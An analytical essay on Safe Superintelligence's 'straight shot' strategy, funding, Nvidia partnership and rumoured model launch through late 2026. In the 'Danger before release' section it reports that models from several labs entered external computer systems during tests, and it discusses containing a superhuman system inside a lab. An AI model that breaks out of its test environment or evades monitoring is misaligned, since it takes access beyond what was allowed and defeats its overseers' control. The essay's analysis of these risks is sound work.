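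Secrecy has a safety justification as well as a commercial one. If SSI found a way to build superintelligence and published it, less careful developers could use it too. A participant in the 2024 forum discussion also defended SSI's lack of a product, arguing that it gives the company room to work on safety problems specific to superintelligence, while a company with a chatbot might settle for shallow control of what the chatbot writes. This fits Leike's complaint that products had pushed safety aside at OpenAI.

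Mowshowitz agreed that having no product lets SSI get more research out of the money it has raised. But he found Sutskever's thinking about alignment fairly shallow in important ways, and thought Sutskever had no real plan beyond showing people the technology early and often. He credited Sutskever with knowing that he lacked answers.

SSI could keep its methods secret and sell nothing while still letting auditors or government evaluators check the safety of its systems under confidentiality agreements. The founders did not mention such an arrangement in their statement.

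Patel described a model whose copies work in different jobs throughout the economy, learn as they go, and then combine what they have learned, which people can't do. One model could learn to do every job this way, and so become superintelligent in practice even if it never rewrote its own software. The stakes are higher because whoever controlled that model would have enormous power, and Sutskever said in the interview that power was "the whole problem".

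Iterative deployment doesn't remove this danger. Customers of OpenAI and Anthropic can use the models, but the companies decide what to build next, who gets access and on what terms. The public does get an early look at where the technology is going, while governments can still make rules for it. If the straight shot worked as Safe Superintelligence's founders described it, governments might have to negotiate with a company that already had a superintelligence. Sutskever expects several to appear at roughly the same time, which would make a monopoly less likely but would still leave a handful of organisations in charge.

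### Danger before release

In 2026, models from several labs entered external computer systems during tests. A model that can act on its own and reach the internet can do damage before it is sold, so not selling it does not by itself contain the risk.

The straight shot removes part of the risk, because a lab without customers doesn't have to worry about criminals signing up for its service. But someone could still steal the model, and the lab's own staff could come to rely on it for research, including research on its successor.

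Yudkowsky and Soares draw the line between "before" and "after" according to what an AI can do, whether or not it has been released. A lab could cross that line during training or an internal test, months before any planned launch. This is a bigger problem for a straight-shot lab, which intends to keep its systems internal until it reaches superintelligence. By then, its security and monitoring would have to contain a system much smarter than the people who designed those safeguards.

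One advantage of SSI's approach is that a model with no customers doesn't need a connection to the outside world, so a small lab could keep it on isolated machines and give few people access. That would be harder for a company whose models run inside other companies' software.

But a superintelligence can't stay isolated if it has to learn on the job. Sutskever told Patel that he imagines something like a brilliant 15-year-old, eager but ignorant, who goes out to become a programmer or a doctor and learns by trial and error. With this kind of continual learning, the system would keep changing after it left the lab, and SSI's tests would have covered only the version that hadn't yet learned very much.

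## Has Safe Superintelligence kept to its plan?

SSI has kept its central promise so far. It has no product on sale, and nothing in the news up to 5 December 2026 shows that it has released a model or published a paper. But Sutskever is less committed to the straight shot than he was in 2024, and in August 2026 one of his investors said SSI's first model was about to come out.

### Research instead of scale

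SSI raised its first $1 billion in September 2024. SSI (2025) lists the investors as NFDG, a16z, Sequoia, DST Global and SV Angel. Daniel Gross, then SSI's chief executive, told Reuters that the company would spend a couple of years on research and development before bringing its product to market. On that schedule, the product would have been due in the second half of 2026.

That December, Sutskever gave a talk at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, that helps explain why he thought a small research lab had a chance. He said that computing power keeps growing as chips improve and companies build bigger data centres, but the supply of text for pre-training doesn't, because there is only one internet. He compared data to a fossil fuel and concluded that pre-training "as we know it" would end.

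He mentioned several possible next steps, including AI agents, training data generated by AI, and letting models compute for longer before they answer. He also showed a chart of the brain and body sizes of mammals. On logarithmic scales, most species lie along one line, but humans and their extinct relatives lie along a steeper one. Evolution had found a different way to scale up brains, so researchers might find one for AI.

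Sutskever expected superintelligence to be different in kind from the models of 2024. It would be agentic, pursuing goals on its own. It would also reason, which would make it less predictable, just as even the best human chess players can't predict the moves of the best chess programs. Deep learning had mostly imitated quick human intuition, so people could usually guess what it would do.

If bigger pre-training runs are about to stop producing worthwhile gains, a lab benefits less from customers who pay for them and more from a new idea. But the unpredictability of a superintelligence counts against SSI, because the harder it is to foresee what a system will do, the harder it is to establish inside a lab that the system is safe, as SSI had promised to do.

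### Google's chips and Meta's offer

In 2025 SSI raised another $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion, according to 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), although it had no revenue. That April, Google's cloud business agreed to sell SSI access to its TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs. Reuters reported that Google's parent company, Alphabet, and the chipmaker Nvidia had invested in SSI.

Meta then tried to buy the company. Sutskever told Patel that the offer came while SSI was raising money at the $32 billion valuation, and that he said no but Gross "in some sense said yes". Gross left on 29 June 2025 to join Meta, according to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says, "We have the compute, we have the team"*. Sutskever became chief executive and Levy president, and Sutskever wrote to staff and investors that "we have the compute, we have the team, and we know what to do".

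Patel later suggested to Sutskever that a founder would be unlikely to leave a company making a lot of breakthroughs. Sutskever answered that the move had let Gross get money for his work quickly, and that nobody else from SSI had gone to Meta. The technical team already reported to Sutskever, so Gross's departure is weak evidence about the research. The refusal to sell is better evidence of commitment to the plan. A sale would probably have made the founders very rich, but it would have put SSI inside a company with products to launch.

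### "Maybe"

Patel's interview with Sutskever, published on 25 November 2025, is the best of the few sources on how Sutskever's thinking has changed. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) said the same day that little was known about SSI beyond the $3 billion it had raised.

When asked whether SSI still planned to go straight to superintelligence, Sutskever said, "Maybe." He still saw a lot of merit in staying out of the market, where companies have to join a "rat race" and make difficult trade-offs. SSI could concentrate on research and come out only when it was ready. But he gave two reasons to change the plan. Superintelligence might take a long time to build, and he thought it would be valuable for the best and most powerful AI to be out in the world.

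Sutskever described the problem of time as pragmatic, and was presumably thinking of money. Later in the interview he forecast that a system able to learn as well as a person, and therefore to become superhuman, was 5 to 20 years away. That puts it between 2030 and 2045, far later than Gross had suggested, so the pragmatic reason for changing the plan may already apply. When Patel asked how SSI would make money, Sutskever said that the company was focusing on research and that the answer would "reveal itself".

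His other reason was that people can't take in powerful AI until they see it, and that reading an essay about what AI will do is not the same as watching it. Sutskever thought that even most people who work on AI couldn't imagine future systems, because those would be so unlike the ones they used every day. Over the past year, this had led him to place more importance on AI "being deployed incrementally and in advance". He said only that this might affect SSI.

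Sutskever's case for releasing AI is almost entirely about what everyone other than the developer learns, while OpenAI's is partly about what the developer learns. When Patel argued that aircraft and Linux had become safer through use, Sutskever didn't dispute the argument, but he didn't adopt it for SSI either. He expected people to behave differently once they saw powerful AI. Fierce competitors would begin to work together on safety, governments and the public would want to act, and AI companies would become "much more paranoid". He thought the companies were relaxed because the AI of the time still made enough mistakes to seem weak.

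A year later, OpenAI and Anthropic were proposing ways to slow or limit AI development, much as Sutskever had predicted. But those companies had shown the public powerful AI by releasing their own models, while SSI had shown nothing. If seeing such AI makes the world more careful, SSI has so far left it to its rivals to show it. Sutskever could reply that this is a reason for SSI not to release a model, because as long as other companies release powerful ones, another from SSI would add little unless it was better than theirs or worked differently.

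### What would count as a straight shot?

Sutskever also described the straight shot in a way that brings it closer to iterative deployment. He told Patel that even under that plan, SSI would release its system gradually, and that the question was what to release first.

The system SSI releases might be less impressive than the name "superintelligence" suggests. Sutskever agreed with Patel that he was describing a mind that can learn to do every job, rather than one that already knows how, and that such a mind would be a superintelligence. But he compared it to an eager 15-year-old, which would not be a superintelligence by the usual definition when it started work. SSI could therefore release a system that was worse at medicine than an ordinary doctor, let it improve through continual learning, and say that it had gone straight to superintelligence. The public would then get weaker AI first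 and stronger AI later, as it does now, but through one system improving rather than new models replacing old ones.

Releasing such a learner would also affect the race. Sutskever thought rivals wouldn't be able to tell how it worked, but would see that something different was possible and try to work out how.

Sutskever was more specific than in 2024 about the goals a safe system would have, but not about how to check that it had them. He suggested building an AI that is "robustly aligned to care about sentient life". He thought this might be easier than making it care about humans alone, because the AI would be sentient too. Patel objected that most sentient beings would eventually be AIs, so this might be a poor goal for anyone who wants people to stay in control. Sutskever conceded that it might not be the best criterion. He also thought it would help to cap the power of the strongest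 superintelligence, but he wasn't sure how.

The founders introduced SSI in 2024 as the world's first straight-shot lab. When Patel asked what made the company different, Sutskever said it was mainly the technical approach. He described SSI as an attempt to test some promising ideas about generalization, which is how well a system copes with situations unlike those it learned from. This was more modest than his written claim, less than five months earlier, that "we know what to do". He also expected all the companies to end up with similar alignment strategies.

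### Does SSI have enough computing power?

Sutskever claimed in the interview that SSI's computing power for research was closer to its rivals' than the difference in fundraising suggested. SSI had raised $3 billion. Other companies had raised much more, but they spent a lot of it running models for customers, and they also needed salespeople, engineers and researchers to work on product features.

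Patel replied that, by public estimates, OpenAI was spending $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone. That figure excludes the cost of serving customers, so Sutskever's main argument doesn't apply to it. If SSI had spent all of its $3 billion on computing in one year, its spending would have been 50–60% of OpenAI's budget for experiments. Spread over three years, the money comes to $1 billion a year, or 17–20% of that budget, and SSI also has to pay its staff from it.

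Sutskever's fallback argument, that large companies divide their computing power among many projects, is more convincing. OpenAI may well spend less than a fifth of its budget for experiments on any one idea, and perhaps nothing on the idea SSI is pursuing. So SSI could match a rival on one line of research, but not on research as a whole.

He also argued that a lab doesn't need the biggest computer to show that a new idea works. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system he helped create, ran on two graphics chips. The researchers who invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used no more than 64 in any one experiment. Patel pointed out that the transformer became the standard only after people had tested it at larger and larger scales, and Sutskever agreed. By this reasoning, SSI could find its idea with little computing power but would eventually need much more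 to prove it was the right one.

### Progress without the missing idea

Sutskever told Patel that what other companies were doing would "go some distance and then peter out". A few days later he wrote on X that one of his points had not come across. He said that scaling up current methods would keep producing improvements and would not stall, but that something important would still be missing.

The clarified version has held up better. In November 2026, Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A week earlier, Mowshowitz had written in *AI #195* (2026) that superintelligent AI researchers might or might not arrive within a year if trends continued.

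None of this contradicts the NeurIPS talk. Sutskever predicted that one way of improving AI would run out, and he named others that might replace it. By the time of the interview, he had heard that companies were already using more computing power for reinforcement learning than for pre-training. He may still be right that people learn from far fewer examples than models do.

The progress is still a problem for SSI's strategy. A small lab with a better idea has plenty of time if its rivals get stuck, but SSI's haven't. AI that can prove the Riemann hypothesis without the missing ingredient might also help Anthropic or OpenAI find that ingredient before SSI does. If Mowshowitz's faster scenario is right, superintelligence could arrive several years before the earliest date in Sutskever's forecast, and someone else would probably build it.

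### Nvidia's investment

SSI and NVIDIA (2026) announced a long-term partnership on 27 July 2026. They said a "substantial investment" and access to Nvidia's new Vera Rubin systems would increase SSI's computing power by an order of magnitude. They did not disclose the size of the investment, but according to *Nvidia to invest $5 billion in Ilya Sutskever’s AI startup, source says* (Seetharaman, 2026), a person briefed on the deal put it at $5 billion in equity. Two people said the companies had reached the agreement within weeks.

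SSI was more direct in posts on X, quoted in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026). It expected to have ten times as much computing power within 12 months and wrote, "We reached the point where our research is worth scaling." This fits what Sutskever had told Patel about testing an idea on a modest scale before building something big. But SSI didn't say what the research had found. It has also never published how much computing power it started with, so outsiders will find it hard to check the tenfold increase due in July 2027. For comparison, $5 billion is about what OpenAI was spending on experiments each year, according to an estimate Patel cited in 2025.

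SSI's total funding is unclear. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) gives a total of $7 billion and mentions $5 billion from Nvidia, but doesn't make clear whether the total includes it. The known rounds of $1 billion and $2 billion add up to the $3 billion that Sutskever gave in the interview, and Nvidia's money would bring the total to $8 billion. If the $7 billion excluded Nvidia's money, SSI would have had to raise another $4 billion that nobody has reported. The $7 billion therefore probably includes Nvidia's money and undercounts the earlier funding, perhaps by leaving out the first round.

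Globes expects Nvidia to get its money back through SSI's purchases of its chips. This would make Nvidia an unusually patient investor, since it could earn money from SSI before SSI had any customers. But SSI would still have to pay for the chips with investors' money, so the arrangement only postpones the question of how SSI will earn revenue.

### The model that was due in August

机器之心 reported that in early August 2026 Gavin Baker, whose firm Atreides Management has invested in SSI, said on the podcast *Invest Like the Best* that SSI planned to release its first model that month. On 26 August Globes reported that Baker expected the launch by early the following week. Baker is in a position to know, but he also benefits if people are excited about SSI. Sutskever said nothing in public about the launch.

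Other rumours were harder to connect to the company. Martin Casado, a partner at a16z, wrote that he had just been given access to what would be the year's most important new model, without naming it. The commentator Andrew Curran repeated an unverified rumour that a lab outside the leading group had made a breakthrough in continual learning. 机器之心 took these as signs of a model from SSI, partly because a16z is one of its investors. Globes quoted a University of Toronto researcher who had tried a model from an unnamed, secretive company and found that it seemed to know everything he had written in 15 years.

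Globes also described how such a model might work. An ordinary language model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers, stay fixed after training. It can read a new document during a conversation, but it loses the information when the conversation ends. SSI's model would supposedly remember what it read by changing its weights as it went. Earlier attempts had made models forget what they knew or lose their safety training. The experts in the article thought SSI had probably solved the problem, but they offered no public evidence. The description does at least match the learner Sutskever described in November.

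SSI had not publicly launched a model by the end of August, and there has been no sign of a launch since. The new models Mowshowitz listed in his introduction on 19 November came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Baker may have been wrong, SSI may have postponed the release, or it may be testing a model privately.

### What is left of the pledge

To launch in August, SSI would have had to break its founding promise that its first product would be a safe superintelligence, or use Sutskever's looser definition. In July it had said only that it did not plan to sell AI products soon, according to 华尔街见闻's *报道：英伟达将向Ilya Sutskever的AI研究实验室投资50亿美元*, which relayed a Bloomberg report. That is a much weaker commitment than selling nothing until superintelligence, and it wouldn't rule out giving a model away.

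The founders also said that their business model would protect them from short-term commercial pressure. SSI has avoided having to serve customers, and Globes counts only a little over 50 employees. But Globes also reports estimates that some investors are pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. If so, the pressure is coming from investors whose money was supposed to prevent it. Globes names no source for these estimates, and Sutskever has shown that he can resist pressure by turning down Meta.

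Outsiders still can't tell whether safety is ahead of capabilities, as the founders promised it would be. The company had published no research by August 2026, as 机器之心 noted. This uncertainty mattered less while SSI was running small experiments. In July, however, SSI decided that its research was ready for ten times the computing power, and the promise was meant to govern decisions of this kind. The posts that Dina quotes from SSI, Sutskever and Levy celebrate the bigger computer but don't discuss safety.
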